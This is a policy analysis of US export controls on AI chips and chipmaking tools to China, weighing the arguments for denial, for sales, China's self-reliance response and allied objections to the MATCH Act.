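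White House officials were less sure that Huawei was so far behind. According to press reports quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), they had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and this finding helped persuade the administration to allow H200 sales. The committee disputed that Huawei was becoming Nvidia's equal and said the company was getting around the controls by linking ever more of its weaker chips. Even if the officials were right about performance, Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and China's main difficulty is making enough chips.

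### What the lead is for

Supporters of keeping advanced chips from China disagree about what a lead in AI would achieve. Amodei argues that if China gets millions of chips, both countries will have very powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it doesn't get them, he expects only the United States and its allies to have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thinks they might turn "a temporary lead" into a durable one.

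Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, says that the contest is not a race to a finish line and "has no end date". If so, the controls have to work for decades, or the United States has to use the time they buy to strengthen its industry and armed forces. On Amodei's view, the controls could succeed by holding for just a few critical years, even if China later caught up in chipmaking.

Amodei has also argued for using the time to make AI safer. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. Quartz reported that he wanted export controls on chips alongside transparency laws and mandatory disclosures about how models behave, and described the programme as a way to gain time. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead may feel it can't wait that long. However,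 export controls slow only Chinese competitors, so an American developer may still skip the tests for fear of being overtaken by another American developer.

### Chips, tools and rented compute

The simplest version of denial is to sell China no AI chips. McGuire defends this policy in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, his response to the January 2026 rule on the H200. He estimated that the rule's 50% limit would let Nvidia sell China about a million H200s. That would make the compute China installs in 2026 3.5 times what it could install with Chinese chips alone.

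McGuire was more worried about the precedent. He expected that if BIS let China buy older chips in proportion to American sales, it would allow Blackwell chips next, and he calculated that the same formula could allow 2.5 million of them in 2027. This would in effect restore the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. McGuire also doubted that BIS could check exporters' promises about military use, since the likely buyers include companies with ties to the Chinese military. He concluded that the best policy was "denying the export of all AI chips to China". His numbers are for what the rule permits, but Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s as of April.

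A chip ban alone would let Chinese designers win the customers that Nvidia loses. When the US government revealed the chip restrictions in September 2022, a month before the rest of the policy, critics said the restrictions would build up China's own industry. Allen called this reasoning sound, but said the critics had seen only part of the plan. The October rule also restricted design software, chipmaking machines and parts for Chinese toolmakers, so that Chinese companies would have the customers but could not make competitive chips.

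McGuire thinks chipmaking tools matter more than chips. The United States can withhold AI chips only as long as China can't make equivalent ones, and tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Feith says that chips give China compute now, while tools let it make advanced chips later. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball testified that many people regard the restrictions on lithography machines as the most important barrier to leading-edge Chinese chips (Ball, 2025). *Secure Line Readout* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that Washington has little direct leverage over China's progress in memory and packaging, but that Congress can still act decisively on the fabrication of logic chips.

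Tools also wear out and need servicing, so a supplier can still put pressure on a fab that already has its machines, but that supplier is often Dutch or Japanese. McGuire says Dutch and Japanese engineers still work at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems, the more advanced kind, to China in 2024. Denying tools therefore depends much more on allies than denying Nvidia chips does. Denying tools also takes longer to have an effect, because a fab takes years to build. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation of decisive AI by 2027 should therefore care more about chips than tools, while the reverse is true for someone who expects decades of competition.

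The broadest version of the case also covers rented compute. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Feith says, "the compute and most of the strategic benefit flows to China". He complained in June 2026 that the government had allowed such rentals for years, and BIS restricted large ones in November. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) recommends laws covering tools, chips and cloud access together, because China can make up for a shortage of one with another. Moolenaar adds a fourth route, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

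### Does denial provoke the rivalry it fears?

Some critics object to the aim itself. They argue that if one country openly tries to hold another back, the other will treat it as an enemy, and both will take more risks. In an early response to Sullivan's speech, Keith Lamb blamed a Cold War mentality and called the American strategy a "recipe for global disorder" in an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (Lamb, 2022). Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that the high-stakes bets of governments and technology companies risk "geopolitical combustion", possibly in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

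Sullivan replies that China had made chip independence a top national priority before anyone in Washington considered these controls. He also thinks the two governments can manage the rivalry. On The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he said the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict. His best example is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. He argues that a stronger United States has more leverage to get such agreements.

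The 2024 agreement shows that the two governments could still cooperate on a grave risk after two years of chip controls, but not that the controls helped. Sullivan accepts that there will be some friction.

The objection is stronger against Amodei. He says the goal is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But a chip ban can't separate military from civilian uses, which was Allen's reason for a total ban. And any Chinese government would try hard to prevent the "commanding and long-lasting lead" that Amodei hopes for the United States and its allies to have.

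### The facts the case depends on

Even someone who accepts the aim could reject the policy if the facts were different. The case depends on these claims:

- **China has far less compute than the United States, even counting smuggled and rented chips.** Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025.
- **The government can stop evasion on a large scale.** Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Moolenaar cites a single alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion.
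- **Fewer chips mean weaker AI and a weaker military.** Chinese developers might instead make up the difference with better methods or by copying American models.
- **Chinese companies can't soon make enough good chips and tools of their own.** The controls must also delay them more than the loss of foreign suppliers spurs them on.
- **Allies will cooperate.** If Dutch and Japanese companies keep supplying and servicing Chinese fabs, American restrictions on tools will mostly move sales from American companies to foreign ones.

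## The case for selling American chips to China

People who want to sell American chips to China want the United States to lead in AI, as their opponents do. But they judge that lead by whose chips and software the world's developers use, while their opponents compare how much compute each country has. They think a ban pushes China's developers to use Huawei's chips and software instead.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has made this case more often than anyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, took it up in 2025. Lutnick gave the bluntest version in a television interview that July, just after the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the US should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning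 the chips and the software that runs on them.

Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that developers write software for the chips they have, and that this software ties them to the seller. The seller spends the revenue on research and stays ahead. If American companies leave China, they say, Huawei will get a protected home market, grow there and then export. They conclude that the United States should keep selling, and that it can protect its lead by selling chips that are a generation old.

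### What ties a developer to Nvidia

Huang doesn't think a ban stops Chinese research. "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own," he said in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He worries more about which chips Chinese models will run on. At a Washington event that CSIS published as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China is "way ahead" on open models, which anyone can download. If Chinese developers build those models for Huawei's chips, users in other countries will have a reason to buy the chips too.

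When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Huang on this in April 2026, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first (*dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026). Patel replied that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any AI chip. Huang asked him to suppose that DeepSeek had optimised the model for Huawei's chips.

Who is right depends on how the software works. Few AI researchers write CUDA code. Most describe their model in Python using PyTorch, a free toolkit. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and runs each one with a kernel, a short program written for a particular kind of chip. A good kernel divides the work among thousands of processing units and fetches numbers from memory just before they are needed. A poorly written one gives the same answer but leaves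 most of the chip idle. Nvidia has been tuning its kernels since it released CUDA in 2007, and outside researchers have written many more for its chips. Anyone who switches to another company's chips has to find replacements for these kernels or write and tune new ones.

Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips involves roughly these steps:

1. Engineers install an adapter that sends PyTorch's operations to the kernels in Huawei's CANN software. A model made of common operations may then run with few changes.
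2. They write new kernels for operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly. Ascend chips multiply matrices in one kind of unit and do most other arithmetic in another, so a line-by-line translation of a CUDA kernel tends to run badly.
3. They replace the software that passes results between chips, and divide the model among the chips again to suit Huawei's memory and links.
4. They check the results. Different chips round numbers differently, and in training small errors can build up until the run fails.

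The model's weights carry over because they are only numbers, so Patel's point is mostly right for running a finished model, which needs fewer kernels and often fewer chips. Training is harder to move. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a successful run, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. But Huawei had already trained a large model of its own on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so a company with enough engineers can do it. AI models that write and test kernels should also make switching easier.

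American chips give the United States influence only if Chinese buyers are willing to depend on them. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, and regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Huang himself gave a reason to avoid dependence when he told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American technology because the United States could cut it off at any time. A Chinese bank or car maker could reason the same way.

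### Research money and Huawei's home market

At the CSIS event, Huang described a "flywheel" in which foreign sales pay for research, and research keeps the American industry ahead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has long made the same argument. A study it commissioned from Boston Consulting Group in 2020 estimated that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue within a few years and force deep cuts in research. In 2023 the association asked the government to hold off on further restrictions until it had studied the effects of the existing ones.

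This part of the argument is now weak for Nvidia. The H20 restriction of April 2025 cost it $10.5 billion in revenue, according to *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). But by October Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales in China, and Huang said any that came would be "a bonus" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia has kept releasing a new generation of chips every year. The argument is stronger for companies that earn a larger share of their revenue in China, such as toolmakers.

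The home-market argument relies on the history of 5G, the mobile network technology. Huang said at CSIS that Huawei had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its equipment to the countries of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. He expects the same with AI chips. He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20–30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years.

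The comparison with 5G leaves out the supply of chips. Huawei built its 5G business while TSMC was still making its chips. TSMC stopped in 2020, and since then Huawei has had plenty of customers at home but too few chips to sell them. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Huawei also can't catch up in AI chips by doubling every year if the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it recently did by Epoch AI's count. Huang's argument would be much stronger if SMIC and CXMT solved their production problems.

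### How much to sell, and to whom

The broadest version of the case is that the United States should sell China nearly everything. Huang came close to this in October 2025 when he called it "a mistake for the United States to not participate" in the Chinese market, but he also said at CSIS that the first priority was to keep sensitive technology from adversaries. Unlike the narrower versions, the broad version accounts for Huawei's progress. An old chip ties Chinese developers to Nvidia only if it is better than what Huawei offers, so the United States has to sell better chips as Huawei improves.

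Lutnick and Sacks wanted to sell China only older chips. Sacks argued in July 2025 that Nvidia could win much of the Chinese market with a less capable chip, so Huawei would not have the whole market to itself while it grew large enough to compete abroad. In December 2025 President Trump applied this approach to the H200, which was then one generation behind Blackwell. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that they would go only to approved customers under conditions that protected national security. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. Within days Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200, apparently because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If he was right, selling older chips could not achieve its main aim of taking market share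 from Huawei.

A third group would restrict China but sell freely to almost everyone else. The semiconductor association supported the second part of this position in January 2025, when it warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would give strategic markets to competitors. Huang praised Trump for scrapping the rule and said, according to Quartz, that "we have to maximize AI diffusion" if the United States wants other countries to build on American technology. This argument assumes that governments in places like the Gulf and Southeast Asia are choosing between American and Chinese chips, and that Huawei has chips to offer them, but not that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia. The main difficulty is that Chinese companies rent or smuggle the chips sold to other countries.

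### What Huang told Congress

At CSIS on 3 December 2025, Huang mocked the idea that people were smuggling his chips. He said one of his data-centre systems weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and added, "I really would love to see it." Exactly a year later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

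Huang first publicly acknowledged the smuggling in his Senate testimony, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also told the senators that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. So Huang already knew of the investigation when he joked about smuggling at CSIS.

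Two days before the Senate hearing, two House committees had questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", although he had earlier been certain that China was not getting smuggled Nvidia chips or using American chips to train its weapons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by its Republican majority, lists basic facts about Megaspeed that he could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold it and why the sales stopped.

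His argument about China changed too. In 2025 he said that America "can't concede the market". In his five-page statement to the House on 1 December 2026, he still argued against tighter controls but accepted that "national security must set the boundaries", according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his shorter statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he doesn't ask for sales to China at all. He keeps the general principle that American technology should underlie the world's AI infrastructure, and adds that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

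Nvidia had gone further in a press release on 30 November, expressing confidence in Congress to decide with the administration which chips may go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities. It also supported writing the new remote-access rules into law. Huang may have changed his mind, or he may have seen that this was a bad week to ask for more sales. He told the senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, but several of them did not believe him. His statement is hard to reconcile with the CSIS event, where he spoke at length about how American technology leadership supports national security.

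None of this refutes the case for sales, which doesn't depend on Huang's honesty. The smuggling is some evidence that Chinese buyers are tied to Nvidia, since they pay extra and take legal risks to get its chips when they could buy Huawei's. But the smuggling also weakens the claim that a ban pushes Chinese developers off American technology, because many of them have kept using it. And it makes a seller's assurances about who will use its chips harder to trust, when the H200 policy relies heavily on them.

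### Who goes without

The main objection to sales is that compute is scarce, so every chip that goes to China is one that an American company can't have. American companies can lose more computing power than China gains, because the memory in the exported chips could have gone into better ones. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same type. The million H200s that McGuire thought the January 2026 rule would allow contain six million stacks, enough for 750,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s. This assumes that memory is the bottleneck and that Nvidia could get everything else it needed for the extra B200s.

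Huang replied to Patel that supply isn't fixed, because Nvidia's suppliers can expand as much as it needs if they have a few years' notice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, answers that Huang keeps saying this without expanding enough. In the short run Mowshowitz has the better argument, since shortages of memory and packaging have lasted for years. The conflict over supply should ease as American customers move to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which use a newer type of memory and a newer TSMC process, although memory makers can shift some of their capacity from the old type to the new.

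Another response is to put American buyers first, as the H200 rule is meant to do. Nvidia now says it has always supported "first and best access" for American and allied customers. But in September 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority by law, and said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist.

Tom's Hardware reported that Patel also raised a security objection, asking whether selling chips would help China build models like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Selling only older chips doesn't fully address this concern, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

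### What would have to be true

The case for sales depends on Chinese developers continuing to use American chips when they can get them, even though their government wants them to stop. If Beijing blocks the purchases, or if switching to Huawei's Ascend chips becomes easy, the United States gains some revenue but little influence.

The case for selling also depends on whether losing sales to Nvidia would hurt Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China does not give it many more customers, although higher prices and a guaranteed market might help it invest. And if China would spend as much on its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sold there, Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without slowing Huawei.

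Selling chips to China could hurt American users if factories have to delay more advanced chips to make the extra ones. The risk to American security depends on how much China could do with a large number of older chips, and whether anyone can prevent their military use after the sale.

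## China's case: self-reliance and restrictions of its own

The Chinese government protests American limits on chip sales, yet it stops its own companies from buying many of the chips that Washington would let them have. These policies are less contradictory than they look, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to trade freely with the rest of the world but does not want China's supply of computing power to depend on decisions in Washington.

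### The complaint against the controls

Chinese officials accuse the United States of abusing the idea of national security, breaking trade rules and trying to hold back China's development. In September 2025, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an investigation into whether American chip measures discriminate against China, and called the measures "containment and suppression" of industries such as computing chips and AI.

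Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead gives this charge some support, since slowing China down is one way to widen that lead. Whatever the motive, the controls hold back civilian companies because they cover every buyer in China.

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first AI chip rule, China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its best legal argument is probably Article XI of the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, which forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and taxes. A licence that officials refuse by default looks like such a restriction. China also invoked the duty to treat all members alike and the agreements on services, investment and patents, according to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the US Trade Representative's record of the case.

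The GATT's security exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. The United States holds that only the member itself can judge this. Its trade office said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, as reported in TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). But three days before China filed its complaint, a WTO panel rejected the same defence of President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The panel did not find that the United States had imposed them in wartime or another "emergency in international relations", Kanth (2022) reports in *Trade*. China's Foreign Ministry said the ruling showed that the exception was no "safe haven" for protectionism, according to Chen, writing for a Chinese chip-industry news site.

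The steel ruling may not help China much. Another clause of the exception covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and BIS justified its chip rule by citing China's policy of sharing technology with its armed forces. A panel could decide that it has the power to review the chip controls, and then uphold them.

No panel has ruled on the question. The US trade office still lists the case as pending, and its last entries are replies from February 2023 to requests by Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. China had little to gain from continuing. Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which now has no members, so a government that loses a case can leave the dispute unsettled by appealing. China now publicises its complaints instead. MOFCOM (2025) said it had issued a report every year since 2023 on American breaches of WTO rules.

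China also objects to the foreign direct product rule, and other countries have reason to object too. Kanth reports that China accused the United States at the WTO of dictating export policy to other members and "trespassing the sovereign rights of the members concerned". Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country applies its law to dealings between companies elsewhere. China weakened its complaint in October 2025 by announcing rare-earth controls that covered foreign-made goods in much the same way.

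### An aim older than the chip controls

Xi Jinping warned against relying on foreign technology long before the United States restricted AI chips. In March 2013 he said that core technologies "cannot be bought with money" because other countries feared a stronger China (translated in *Lost in Translation*, by the private intelligence company Strider). He raised the subject again in a speech on 28 May 2018, while the American ban on ZTE was in force (translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping*). According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, he described high-end chips as a bottleneck and said China could guarantee its economic and military security only if it controlled core technologies itself.

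In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He named government procurement as one of the means, according to CSET's translation of the official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In July 2026 he listed integrated circuits among the country's priority sectors and admitted that China used its science and technology investment inefficiently, according to Beijing Review's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026).

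The five-year plan for 2026–2030 promises "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The Brussels think tank Bruegel adds that these measures cover integrated circuits and that the plan treats AI as a single state project, from chips to applications. But the government also wants Chinese companies to use AI widely and soon. The plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits and has a separate chapter on computing power, according to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a note by the consultancy Kreab. Over the next few years these goals conflict, because the quickest way to get more compute is to buy Nvidia chips.

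Much of the money for self-reliance comes from the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies such as SMIC. Its backers include the finance ministry and the large state banks. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The controls on AI chips didn't create the policy, since the first round came eight years before them, but they may have enlarged it, since the largest round came after them. Some of the money may have been misused. In 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the fund's general manager.

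The government also steers customers to Chinese chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The same month, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work.

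### Blocking the H20 and rationing the H200

Private companies mostly received informal instructions. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a "back door" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed a bill in May requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

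China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

The H200 was harder to refuse because it was much better. Beijing held back purchases for the first half of 2026 and then began to allow a few. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that selected companies would be able to buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

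By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, a tenth of the number the United States had cleared each to buy. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile was almost as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. The stockpile also equalled about 30% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute in China at the end of that year.

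Nvidia then stopped shipping the H200 to China. Its chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Why refuse chips during a shortage?

One reason is that American supply is unreliable, as Washington's reversals over the H20 showed. A Chinese company that builds its services around Nvidia's chips can't be sure of getting more of them next year.

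Chinese chips also need skilled users. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that many Chinese chips failed to develop because they lacked a community of engineers around them. Developers who have to make a model work on Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the software and write kernels that others can reuse. Few would take the trouble if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. So Huawei may gain if Nvidia is kept out of China, even if it can already sell every chip it makes, because it needs the best Chinese developers to use its chips for demanding work.

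The policy of favouring Chinese chips for inference fits this aim, because they can replace Nvidia's chips sooner in inference than in other work. But it also means giving up some of the H200's value. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that inference was the H200's main strength.

Beijing could also refuse chips because Chinese companies could rent compute abroad or buy smuggled chips, which Epoch AI says are legal to sell inside China. But the shortage is expensive. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

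### Who wants what inside China

Companies that train and run AI models want more Nvidia chips now. In the 2024 interview Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Alibaba blamed the American restrictions when it cancelled the planned spin-off of its cloud business in 2023. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, but six months later Tencent said it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. Reuters reported that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion. These orders are better evidence of what the companies want than their public statements, since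 Chinese executives have good reason not to criticise government policy.

Chinese chipmakers gain from the restrictions on Nvidia. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips. He admitted that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones but said that linking many of them together could make up the difference. In September, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, urged Asian countries to stop relying on Nvidia's type of chip for AI.

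Some companies could both lose and gain from a shortage of Nvidia chips. Alibaba buys them for its cloud business but also designs its own AI chips, which sell better if Nvidia's are scarce. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2024 that the American restrictions had hurt the company, but that China would eventually make its own high-end chips.

Government planners are in effect asking China's AI companies to accept higher costs and slower progress now so that the country has a better chip industry later. Analysts told Feng that the limited H200 purchases were a "middle-ground solution" to ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers improved their own. If those manufacturers take much longer than expected, the AI companies could lose customers and researchers that they can't easily win back.

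Chinese scholars have also questioned how much China can gain from separating its technology from America's. In January 2022, before the AI chip controls, a Peking University institute headed by the international relations scholar Wang Jisi concluded that both countries would lose from a technological split and that China would probably lose more. The report soon disappeared from the institute's website, which suggests that other scholars who agree may keep quiet.

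### China's response to the remote-access rule

China's Foreign Ministry and Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned the remote-access rule the day after BIS published it on 16 November 2026. The Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and that the rule went against an understanding between the two presidents. It asked for talks and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

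Because of the rule, Chinese companies can no longer count on renting abroad the Nvidia chips that Beijing bars them from importing, so Beijing's own restrictions hurt them more. Beijing could respond by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, or it could accept slower progress and push companies towards Chinese chips.

In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Tao (2026) quoted the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang blamed the cost of large training clusters and said the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck in chipmaking. But he thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, said a long halt in H200 shipments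 would speed up the move to Chinese chips.

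## The case for narrower controls and negotiated limits

Like China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea object when Washington claims control over foreign-made goods. These three countries supply much of the equipment and memory that China wants. Their governments accept some limits on those sales, but fewer than Washington does, and they want to set the limits themselves. A separate group, mostly of researchers, thinks a race between the United States and China is more dangerous than Chinese progress in AI. It prefers limits that both countries negotiate and can check.

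### What the allies control, and what they refuse

In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced chipmaking tools. From that September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the silicon. The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models that SMIC could also use for advanced chips. BIS claimed control over those in October 2023 because they contain American parts, so ASML needed Washington's permission to ship them to certain Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, which returned the decisions to The Hague but changed little for Chinese buyers.

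Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition and etching. It eased the requirement for 42 friendly countries and territories and, like the Dutch government, did not name China in its rule.

South Korea did not join the 2023 agreement. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory fabs in China, so Seoul has mostly asked Washington for exemptions. In October 2023, BIS gave the two companies standing permission to bring American tools into those fabs. In August 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the permission, then granted annual licences instead.

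The allies are reluctant partly because they would lose sales. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, and *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) puts the expected share for 2026 at roughly 20%. The allies also fear retaliation. Three days after the Dutch government published its 2023 rule, China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it restricted tools further, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of minerals.

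Allied companies doubt American motives too. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated". *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, argues for tighter controls on chipmaking tools but calls the allies' frustration understandable. Washington asks their companies to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell China some advanced AI chips.

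### Servicing, and the bill to make allies match

The sharpest dispute is over machines already in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and others still service them, although American toolmakers would need a licence to do so. FDD Action (2026) argues that ending this service could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years". Nobody has tested that estimate, and Chinese fabs could stockpile parts, strip some machines to repair others and train their own engineers, though the machines would probably produce fewer good chips in the meantime.

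A group of Republicans and Democrats introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to force the issue. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Congress stepped in because BIS had not substantively updated its controls since December 2024. U.S. Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the version that its sponsors introduced, would work as follows:

1. American officials ask each allied supplier to ban sales of listed tools throughout China, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing fabs that make advanced chips.
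2. After 150 days, which officials may extend once by up to 90, they tell Congress which allies have not complied.
3. BIS extends American control to those allies' tools. It can do so directly or by restricting the American components inside them.
4. If an ally later adopts matching controls, BIS may lift its own.

The April text covers all immersion DUV machines, however old. It defines servicing to include software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so ASML could not advise a customer by telephone.

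The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Up to $9 billion of the company's sales were at risk, according to an earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

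On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes a version of the MATCH Act. According to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보, the new version keeps the 150-day deadline and the threat to extend American control. It names immersion DUV machines and the bonding tools that join dies, which are important for making HBM. Chris McGuire told Reuters that its tool controls were weaker than the original's. Both houses must still pass the bill, and the President must sign it.

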